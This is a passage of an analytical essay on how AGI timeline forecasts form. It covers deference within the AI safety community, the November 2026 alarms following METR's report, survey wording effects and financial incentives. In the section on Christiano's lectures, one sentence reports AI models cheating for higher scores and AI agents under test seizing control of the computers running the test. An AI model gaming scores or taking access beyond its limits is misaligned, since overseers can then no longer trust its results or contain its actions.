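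Members of the community also describe social pressure that has little to do with evidence. They find open pressure easier to resist than a shared sense of which views are reasonable. Someone who departs from that shared sense without a quick, clear reason comes across as difficult, which most people want to avoid. These accounts are anecdotal, and nobody has counted how many people keep longer timelines to themselves.

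Another commenter on Clarke's post described a habit of "anti-deference" towards outside critics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that current methods cannot produce AGI. The commenter suggested that if nobody in the group takes him seriously, his doubts may make members even surer that AGI is close. The commenter thought the group also neglected whole fields, including mainstream cognitive science and the history of technology.

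Selection can produce agreement even when nobody is pressured or persuaded. Suppose that one in five qualified people expects AGI within ten years, and that these people are four times as likely as the others to take a job in AI safety. Out of every 100 qualified people, the 20 who expect AGI soon will supply as many recruits as the other 80, so half of the recruits will hold a view that only a fifth of qualified people hold. A new recruit who judges expert opinion by their colleagues' views will overestimate how many qualified people expect AGI that soon.

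Listeners can also mistake a planning date for a forecast. Suppose a safety researcher thinks there is a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. If AGI comes by 2030, few people will have had time to prepare, so a year of her work might be worth four times as much as it would be if AGI came later. The early cases contribute 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the expected value of her work, and the later ones contribute 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so she sensibly plans for 2030 and tells her colleagues that. If they take 2030 as her median, they will think she expects AGI ten years earlier than she does.

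Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gave advice of this kind in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). He thought it less likely than not that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027, yet he wrote that a plan that needs more time than that is not a good plan. He added that a plan that fails if things take longer isn't good either, and he worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. But a reader who remembers only the advice to be ready for 2027 will think he predicted an earlier date than he did. Unlike copying, this mistake nearly always makes dates earlier, because people have more reason to prepare for the early cases.

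### The alarm of November 2026

In November 2026, three of the five people whom Clarke's respondents had named most often warned about AI within weeks of one another. The magazine Mother Jones presented their statements together. Kokotajlo wrote that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Christiano saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. Cotra wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

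The community is small. Cotra works at METR, which grew out of the non-profit of her husband, Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Mother Jones noted that expecting an overthrow of the government by May was an outlying view even among people who fear AI takeover. Most of them still expected the extreme risks to be a few years away.

One explanation for the timing is that they had all seen the same new evidence. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) name this report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as the biggest reason they changed their minds. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo is one of the co-authors.

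This explanation is more convincing because the group's earlier forecasts show what its members expected before the report. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, Kokotajlo revised his median forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. He moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. At that time, Kokotajlo gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

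By 10 November, all the co-authors thought this milestone would probably come in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group. People should change their minds a good deal when something they considered that unlikely happens. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

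There is also evidence for the other explanation, mutual influence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. Her post came out on 6 November, four days before theirs, so they knew her reaction before they published their own. She had not worked on METR's investigation or seen the unredacted report. As Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had removed most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much AI contributed, so readers had to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Because they couldn't inspect the evidence themselves, they also had more reason to watch how others reacted to it.

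On 11 November, *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) described METR's findings and quoted Cotra as a commentator well placed to understand them. A reader who came across METR, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Häggström that week would have seen four warnings based largely on one investigation of one company.

Mowshowitz thought the shorter timelines were an improvement but asked why people had needed METR when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. In *AI #194* (2026), he wrote that there had been "too much updating" and that only part of it was catching up. But AI companies have an incentive to make impressive claims, so confirmation from METR was useful even to people who had already heard the companies' claims. Some people may also have felt free to voice a fear only after respected colleagues had done so.

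In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano's reasons besides METR's report included AI's progress in mathematics, models that cheat for higher scores, and an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took control of the computers running the test. Other people can weigh these public facts for themselves.

The speakers' probabilities also differed more than their tone did. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Later that month, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagreed,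 but far less than in their debate three years earlier, when their timelines differed by a factor of about ten.

Forecasters can also double count data. Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that many famous charts of an approaching takeoff use the same data and the same METR measure, which is the length of task that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project used several methods for its November update, which gave dates for the superhuman AI researcher from early 2027 to mid-2028. Their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the methods rely on Anthropic's recent progress. One adjusts the group's older model to match METR's estimate for Anthropic, and another extends a graph that Anthropic published about its own automation. If that progress turns out to be unusual or temporary, both will be wrong.

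An outsider should therefore not count the November alarms as three independent confirmations, whichever explanation is right. If the forecasters were responding to shared evidence, it is useful that three experienced people checked what METR's report implied, but they all relied on the same report. If they were also influencing one another, their checks were not fully independent either.

Dated private forecasts could show how much a group's forecasts changed because of evidence and how much because its members influenced one another. Each person would write down a probability for the same precisely defined event before the report came out, again after reading it alone, and a third time after a few weeks of conversation. If the evidence was the main influence, most of the change would appear in the second forecast. If members mainly influenced one another, most of it would appear in the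 third, and their forecasts would move closer together although no new data had arrived. They would also need to record which arguments they had heard, since people can converge for good reasons when a colleague spots something they missed.

The AI Futures Project's public forecasts supply the first of these entries for its own members, but not the second, because Kokotajlo and Lifland had read Cotra's post before they published their new dates. Another test is how people respond to new evidence against short timelines. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data than METR had and found, on a similar measure, only a small increase in the pace of its own progress. If people lengthened their timelines a little after reading this, that would show they were following the data. If only the alarming reports changed their forecasts, the social explanation would look stronger.

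### When deference does harm

Experts in every field defer to one another. A heart surgeon relies on a radiologist's reading of a scan, and a climate scientist uses temperature records that other people compiled. AI forecasting draws on computer science, economics, chip manufacturing and politics, and nobody has mastered all of them. Adopting a better-informed person's forecast can make someone's view more accurate even if they understand less about the reasons for it. The people who repeated Hassabis's forecast in 2018 were right. Clustering can also be useful. Clarke notes that a community needs groups doing serious work on different assumptions about timelines, and people who work together will tend to share theirs.

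On this view, deference does harm only when it is hidden or circular. Someone who says "2040" without adding "because Cotra thinks so" invites listeners to count Cotra's evidence twice. Cotra, Häggström and the AI Futures Project handled METR's report better, since they all named it as their source.

Circular deference can raise confidence without new evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben have separate evidence, and each thinks an event is 60% likely, or odds of three to two. When they compare notes, they should multiply their odds together, which gives nine to four, or 69%. A month later, each hears the other say 69% and mistakes it for new evidence. If they multiply the odds again, they reach 84%, and one more round takes them to 96%.

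The comparison with other fields is limited because AGI forecasters don't yet have a record that shows whose judgment is reliable. A hospital can find out fairly soon whose scan readings are reliable, because surgeons and later tests confirm or contradict them. Without such a record, even open, one-way deference is risky. If fifty people all adopt the same person's forecast, their errors are perfectly correlated, and their forecasts together provide only as much evidence as one, even if they all name their source.

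## Do insiders expect faster progress than outsiders?

The heads of AI companies usually name earlier dates for AGI than AI researchers as a whole do, and the public expects slower progress than experts do. But on one question in 2026, superforecasters, who are chosen for their unusually accurate record on short-range questions about world events, expected AI to advance faster than AI experts did. Some apparent gaps between groups also arise because pollsters asked them about different events.

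### The forecasts side by side

AI Impacts, the group that Grace and Christiano started, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its main question asks when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone adopts it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the date for an even chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The date had moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

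AI Impacts calculates these dates by fitting a curve to each researcher's probabilities, averaging the curves, and finding the year when the average reaches 50%. The result is not the typical researcher's answer. For example, if two of three researchers see a 60% chance of a milestone by 2035 and the third sees none, the average is only 40%. The group's date is then later than 2035, even though most of the researchers think the milestone is more likely than not by that year.

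The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, so most are not insiders.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panellists how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance but a slightly earlier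 year, 2047.

People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. If an expert sees a 20% chance of no AGI this century, their overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is rough, since the medians may come from different people, but it is a fairer comparison with AI Impacts' 2042 than 2050 is.

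Company leaders rarely give probabilities. In March 2025, the same month as Anthropic's statement to the US government, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away.

| Who | Event | Asked | Sample | Median or stated date | Compare only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | October 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | The same question in other years |
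| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | The same | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole analysis | 2042 | The same question in other years |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every occupation | October 2023 | 774 | 2116 | The same question in other years |
| LEAP experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | Panel of over 300 | 2050, if before 2100 | LEAP superforecasters |
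| LEAP superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | Panel of 60 | 2047, if before 2100 | LEAP experts |
| LEAP public | AI does 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | April–May 2026 | Panel of 1,400 | 2037 | LEAP experts (2030) and superforecasters (2028) |
| Metaculus users | General AI, by the site's criteria | 2025 | Anyone who joins in | 2031 | Metaculus in 2023 (2039) |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | March 2025 | One company | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Nothing else here |
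| Demis Hassabis | AGI | March 2025 | One person | 2030 to 2035 | Nothing else here |

The dates listed for Anthropic and the LEAP experts are more than twenty years apart. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but LEAP's definition is very demanding, Anthropic's statement isn't a median, and the two were made more than a year apart.

Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*, gives a forecast that is easier to compare. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is 16 years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median. He doesn't require AI to beat top professionals or to be sold at a reasonable price, so his easier target must explain some of the gap. I doubt it explains all of it, but nobody has asked the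 panel his question.

Forecasts from 2021 to 2023 give little sign that insiders as a group expected much faster progress than everyone else, though the definitions differ here too. Grace and colleagues list several of these forecasts alongside their own. AI researchers gave 2060 in the 2022 survey. Of two prominent insiders, Cotra gave a median of 2040 in 2022, twenty years earlier than the researchers, and Karnofsky gave a median of 2060 in 2021, the same as theirs. In 2023, the researchers said 2047, the forecasting group Samotsvety said 2043, and Metaculus forecast 2039.

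### How far wording moves the answer

The 2023 survey's date for all occupations was 69 years later than its date for all tasks. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 56 years in 2024. The two dates should be close together, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every job.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Before they reached the question about all occupations, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace,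 Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may associate occupations with physical work, or may predict when employers will adopt the machines instead of when the machines could do the work. No experiment has separated these explanations. For now, people can cite the 2024 survey to claim either that AI researchers expect full automation within 20 years or that they expect it near the end of the century.

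Forecasts depend on how the question is asked, even when the event is the same. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both forms estimate the same probabilities, but the first put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts combines the two with equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate. If a pollster used the first form in San Francisco and the second in Boston, the San Francisco forecast would be 17 years earlier even if people in both cities held identical views.

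Looser definitions of AGI produce much earlier dates. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, describing AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% within three to five. In total, about two-thirds thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. The poll is small and nearly two years newer than AI Impacts' latest survey, so the earlier dates can't be attributed entirely to the definition. But the definition probably matters, since a fifth of the researchers are unlikely to believe that machines already do every task better and more cheaply than people.

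An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would later say that each description best matched what had happened. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that these percentages aren't the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone could be sure that rapid progress won't happen and still expect a fifth of the panel to say that it did. The institute revised its report.

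Wording can enormously change people's estimates of unfamiliar risks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. When the question included example odds of other rare events, their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their estimates would probably change less.

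### Does place make a difference?

The largest regional gap on record comes from the first AI Impacts survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018). Respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. For the two countries with the most respondents, China and the United States, the figures were 28 and 76 years. The groups were small, with 68 people from Asia and 64 from North America, but in a regression that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question, North Americans still expected to wait nearly three times as long.

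The gap was much smaller for some concrete questions. Asians and North Americans both expected machines to be able to drive trucks in about ten years (10.2 and 10.6), but their forecasts for the automation of all jobs were 64 years apart. As with *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, the forecasts were similar for the next decade but diverged after it.

By 2023 the regional difference had shrunk. Respondents from Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than the other respondents as a group. The sample was also much larger, including 624 people from Asia and 414 from North America.

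Neither result is much evidence about the Bay Area, because "region" means the place where someone took their first degree. A researcher who studied in Beijing and now works at OpenAI counts as Asian, and the North American group includes people who have never lived in the Bay Area. The 2016 result does make it less likely that American technology culture as a whole produced short timelines, since people educated in the United States had some of the longest. But a strong local effect in San Francisco could still disappear in a national average.

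The split between industry and universities is more relevant to this question. In 2023, people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among a sample of respondents as among non-respondents. Grace and colleagues found that most of the respondent characteristics they checked, including citations and time in the field, had no statistically significant effect on timelines, which is mildly reassuring about the missing industry staff. But "industry" covers everyone from a bank's data scientist to an OpenAI engineer, and survey participants are found through their published papers. The leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences used to find them, so AI Impacts thinks these companies' researchers were probably under-represented in the 2024 survey as well.

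None of these surveys isolates the Bay Area, and LEAP's 2026 results give no breakdown by region or employer. The Carnegie survey of Californians did separate Bay Area residents, but it covered their use of AI and attitudes to it. There is therefore no direct measurement of whether living or working around San Francisco shortens people's timelines.

### Months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, first alone and then in teams. If the groups disagreed because each had missed the other's best arguments, their forecasts should have moved closer together.

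Only some of the experts specialised in AI. The question about AI causing human extinction by 2100 drew answers from 88 superforecasters, 15 experts on existential risk in general, and 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks. Grace and colleagues give the median probabilities as 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, 2% for nuclear and biological experts, and 4.75% for the experts on existential risk in general. The AI experts' median is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%.

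The nuclear and biological experts had no special view of what was happening inside AI companies, yet their answer was much closer to the AI experts' than to the superforecasters', so inside knowledge of AI is a poor explanation for it. People who worry about catastrophes may be more likely to study them for a living, or years of studying catastrophes may make them seem more likely. Superforecasters have learned to forecast on questions where predictions of dramatic change are usually wrong.

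Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. That rate is about five times the recent one and half the usual threshold for explosive growth. The superforecasters' median reportedly fell from 5% to 2.5% during the tournament while the AI experts' stayed at 25%, so the experts' median went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

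People can agree about evidence and still end up further apart in their forecasts. Suppose both groups later accept a finding that multiplies the odds of such growth by four. A superforecaster at 2.5%, or odds of 1 to 39, moves to 4 to 39, which is about 9%. An AI expert at 25%, or 1 to 3, moves to 4 to 3, which is about 57%. The gap grows from 22.5 percentage points to about 48, even though both used the evidence correctly. The difference comes from their starting estimates, and the tournament could not settle which was better. However, both groups underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, the superforecasters especially, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

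The institute then tried a more intensive version with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Over about two months in 2023, each person spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The participants changed their views very little after so much work, so misunderstanding is an unlikely cause of the disagreement, at least among these 22, whom the institute had picked because they disagreed. The result is weaker evidence about timelines, because both sides thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards. One side could be more afraid of AI without expecting faster progress.

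### Insiders and economists on growth

Forecasts of economic growth avoid some of the trouble with definitions, since 5% growth means the same thing to an engineer as to an economist. In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham compared growth forecasts from people he called "AI insiders" with those from economists. The insiders expected far more growth.

This difference is harder to attribute to wording than the gap between Anthropic and LEAP, but the two groups may still be answering different questions. An economist asked about AI and growth may have in mind the AI of the next few years, used much as firms use software now, while an insider may assume AGI and work out what would follow. They might then disagree only about when AGI will arrive, or only about what it would do to the economy. To find out, someone would have to ask both groups to forecast growth assuming that a precisely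 described system exists by a given date. Economists also have objections to forecasts of explosive growth that don't depend on timelines.

Comparing published forecasts can also exaggerate the difference between typical insiders and typical outsiders. An economist who expects AI to add a little to growth has reason to write a paper about it, and so does an insider who expects AI to transform the economy. Insiders who expect nothing unusual have less reason to write about growth.

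### Selection, influence and information

In 2015, AI Impacts looked for selection effects in AI forecasts by comparing public predictions of human-level AI from different groups. People working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The gap was only about five years between the most optimistic members of each group, but about sixty years between the least optimistic. This is roughly the pattern to expect if sceptics stay out of AGI research, because their absence would remove late dates from the field's predictions but leave the early ones. AI Impacts thought such selection could bias experts' dates by decades. However, the same pattern could also appear if sceptics joined the field and changed their minds.

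The 2023 survey has a similar puzzle. Among researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it only a little. Thinking about the subject may have made the first group more worried, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell which, and no survey taken at a single point in time could show it.

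LEAP surveys the same people over time. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, respondents placed the AI of 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public, which cut the gap between experts and superforecasters by about half in nine months.

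The superforecasters' move toward the experts is what we would expect if experts had simply seen the evidence earlier, and it fits that explanation better than the idea that experts live in a bubble. The shift was modest, though, and 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. Excitement could also have reached superforecasters along with the evidence, since they read the same newspapers and essays as everyone else. But the public hears plenty of that excitement too, and its forecasts hardly moved.

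Private information helps mainly with near-term forecasts, but experts, superforecasters and the public gave nearly the same answers to the nearest-term question in the 2026 survey. LEAP asked what length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Private information about current models is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the groups disagree about the long run.

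That conclusion has a limit, because most of LEAP's experts don't have inside information. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its published results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone who had worked with Mythos before then had good reason to think the panel's forecasts for December were too low. Their advantage over people who read METR's results ended that day.

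## Does money push forecasts earlier?

An AI company that must raise money years before it makes a profit has a reason to name an early date for AGI. Suppose investors give the company a 20% chance of building AGI, think the company would then be worth $10 trillion, and want a return of 25% a year for the risk. If they expect AGI in four years, that chance is worth about $820 billion today. If they expect it in twelve, the same chance is worth about $140 billion, or one-sixth as much.

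Employees have the same interest because AI companies pay them partly in shares. Nonprofits compete for donations, and donors are more likely to fund work on a danger expected in five years than on one expected in fifty.

Money can make the forecasts the public hears earlier without anyone lying. If ten founders sincerely disagree about when AGI will arrive, and investors back the three with the earliest dates, those three get the staff, the computers and the interviews. The public then hears mostly short timelines, even though no founder has changed their mind. Other incentives discourage early forecasts, because a date that passes without AGI is embarrassing and a company that calls its next product dangerous invites regulation.

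Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77% more than in 2025. These four can pay for much of it with money from their older businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on new investors. On 29 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The Business Times had described OpenAI in August as heading for a stock-market listing. Anthropic's valuation in May was just under $1 trillion.

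These figures don't show whether the money influences the forecasts. Investors may pay such prices because company leaders talk about AGI, or investors and leaders may both be responding to the same fast-growing sales.

### The "timelines scam" and the reply

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made the best-known version of the accusation in a 2019 post called "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that funding and prestige pushed people towards short timelines, and cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected something like AGI within ten years. She was especially suspicious of researchers who gave an early date but kept their reasons secret in case publishing them helped someone build AGI sooner, which left outsiders unable to check the forecast. As a partial remedy, one reader suggested publishing the probabilities and saying how much of the reasoning behind them was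 private.

One of Taylor's examples was the Human Brain Project. In 2009 its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose the project for up to €1 billion in funding. It ended in 2023 having produced useful tools and maps of the brain, but no such simulation. The case shows that a near-term forecast can attract public money and be badly wrong. It can't show how often this happens, since Taylor chose it because it failed.

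Scott Alexander replied that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked in nonprofits, and that many of Taylor's targets were AI professors. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but thought this mattered only to someone who had taken their timeline from businesses. He objected mainly to her method, arguing that a writer can make almost any belief look like the product of bias by listing only the pressures on one side, so such a list should hardly change readers' minds. He suggested asking AI researchers which views they would feel uncomfortable stating.

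Taylor answered that she could not have written an equally strong essay about bias towards long timelines without lying, and that courts also hear each side's case separately. I think Alexander was right that her list could not show which way the bias runs overall. But as another commenter explained, his point about nonprofits is weaker than it looks, because think tanks and universities sell advice, and a technology full of promise and danger makes that advice easier to sell.

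Others in the discussion described pressure towards late dates. Researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding dried up after earlier promises failed, treated long timelines as the respectable view and feared another collapse. A more recent complaint is that funders once favoured late dates. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* claims that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford held badly mistaken timelines, and that these beliefs controlled funding and crowded out better ones. The post asks readers to test this view by trying to refute it. If it is right, researchers seeking grants in those years had a financial reason to forecast later dates.

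Safety nonprofits may also depend less on early forecasts than companies do. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a late-2025 post by a critic of short timelines, argues that the movement's optimism about AI's abilities is also encouraging AI investment. One reader replied that a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade was enough to justify the movement's safety work. A charity that accepts this reasoning can appeal for funds with a median forecast of 2050, as long as it sees some chance of transformative AI in the next ten years. A company that has to justify a $1 trillion valuation has less room to forecast a late date.

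Evidence that a forecaster had a motive doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Six years after Taylor's post, a participant who had been sceptical wrote that the people talking up AI in 2019 had been right that others underrated it, whatever their incentives.

### Essays by company leaders

*The Compulsory Imaginary* compares two essays about the future that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published on their personal websites in autumn 2024. Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age", about 1,000 words long, presents AI as the next stage after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up decades of disputed research as "deep learning worked". Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" is ten times as long. Amodei first explains that he had avoided writing about AI's benefits partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists. He then describes the defeat of most diseases, a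 doubled human lifespan and the lasting success of liberal democracy.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* finds the same four habits in both essays. Each author distances himself from prophecy but goes on to make prophecies. Each presents AGI as the next step in history, although it depends on decisions that companies and investors could make differently. Each admits risks but doesn't let them change his hopeful conclusion. Each also describes a future in which his company seems necessary, while leaving out its competitors, revenue and investors.

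The essays also mix different kinds of claims. Amodei guesses that AI could make biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. People will eventually be able to check that forecast. But he is also open to a thousand years of progress in the same period. *The Compulsory Imaginary* points out that no model produced this range, yet the numbers make the whole vision seem like the result of a calculation. A reader who trusts Amodei on laboratory work may also trust his hopes for democracy, though running an AI company gives him no special authority on that subject.

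This kind of close reading can count almost anything against an author, since ignoring the risks can be read as hype and discussing them as a way to win trust. *The Compulsory Imaginary* tries to avoid this problem by checking whether a caveat narrows the claims that follow. By that test, I think it is too hard on Amodei. He lists five things that would hold back even a very intelligent machine, such as the speed of physical experiments, and his main forecast is at the low end of his range.

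Talk of inevitability may support the companies' valuations, and talk of helping humanity may keep regulators friendly. *The Compulsory Imaginary* calls this financial explanation incomplete. Because the two companies have reason to sound different from each other, it attributes their similar language to the position they share. But that position includes a constant need for capital, so the similarity can't be used to separate the effect of money from the effects of everything else they have in common. A comparison with essays by professors who own no shares in AI companies would help, as would evidence about what readers believed afterward.

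### What the companies tell investors

If company leaders chose early dates mainly to impress the public, their financial plans should be more modest than their speeches. Anthropic's were, to some extent. The company had told the US government to expect powerful AI by early 2027, but an internal projection that reached journalists put its 2029 revenue at about $150 billion. In spring 2026 its revenue was running at $30 billion a year, after growing about 300-fold in three years, so the projection implied only fivefold growth over the next three. That $150 billion is also just 0.14% of current world output of $111 trillion, which seems little for the "country of geniuses in a data center" that Amodei describes.

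Both statements can still be sincere. Competition between AI companies could pass most of the benefit on to customers, or customers could be slow to change how they work. Finance departments also like targets they can beat, and Anthropic's revenue was already running above $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters. The gap suggests that the company's financial planners did not treat the public date as a commercial certainty, but it does not show that nobody there believed the date.

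OpenAI has made claims to investors at least as bold as its public claims. In a 2023 account of its corporate structure, it advised investors in its for-profit arm to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. This is a real warning about risk, but it also suggests a greater reward than an ordinary company could offer.

A prospectus for a stock-market listing would be a better comparison for the speeches. American law makes a company liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, and the protection it gives to forward-looking statements does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. If a company's leaders give 2028 as their date in interviews but its prospectus says only that AGI may never arrive, the difference is some evidence of how firmly they hold that date. The evidence is imperfect because lawyers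 have their own reasons to list every way the business could fail.

### When a forecaster bets on the forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm when he published "Situational Awareness." By late 2025, the firm managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune. Readers who believed the essay had a reason to invest with him, and any who bought shares in chip makers or power companies could raise the price of investments like his.

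Aschenbrenner's fund is limited evidence that money shaped the forecast in his essay. He had worked on controlling future superintelligence at OpenAI before he had a fund, so he may have started the fund because of the forecast. An investor whose holdings depend on a forecast also loses money if it is wrong, while a salaried commentator does not. But this incentive to be accurate is weaker for a fund manager, who earns fees on other people's money, and AI-related shares can rise for years on ordinary demand for chips, whether or not AGI arrives in 2027. Good returns would show that he was right to expect heavy spending on AI, but they would be much weaker evidence about his date for AGI.

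### What interest rates imply

Most holders of government bonds gain nothing by persuading the public that AGI is near or far. They make money by being right about the future. In an online post that they later turned into a paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this to test short timelines against a standard formula from economics:

r = d + k × g

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is the expected growth rate of the economy. The term d measures impatience, including the chance of not living to enjoy one's savings. The term k measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to having little now and plenty later. With impatience of 1%, k equal to 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate should be 3%. If everyone were certain of explosive growth at 30% a year, the real rate should be 31%.

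If incomes grew 30% a year, they would be almost 14 times as high after ten years. Someone who expected that would see little reason to save now and would rather borrow against their future wealth. With many people wanting to borrow and few wanting to lend, interest rates would have to rise. A high chance of human extinction would have a similar effect, because people would have less reason to save for a future they might not live to see.

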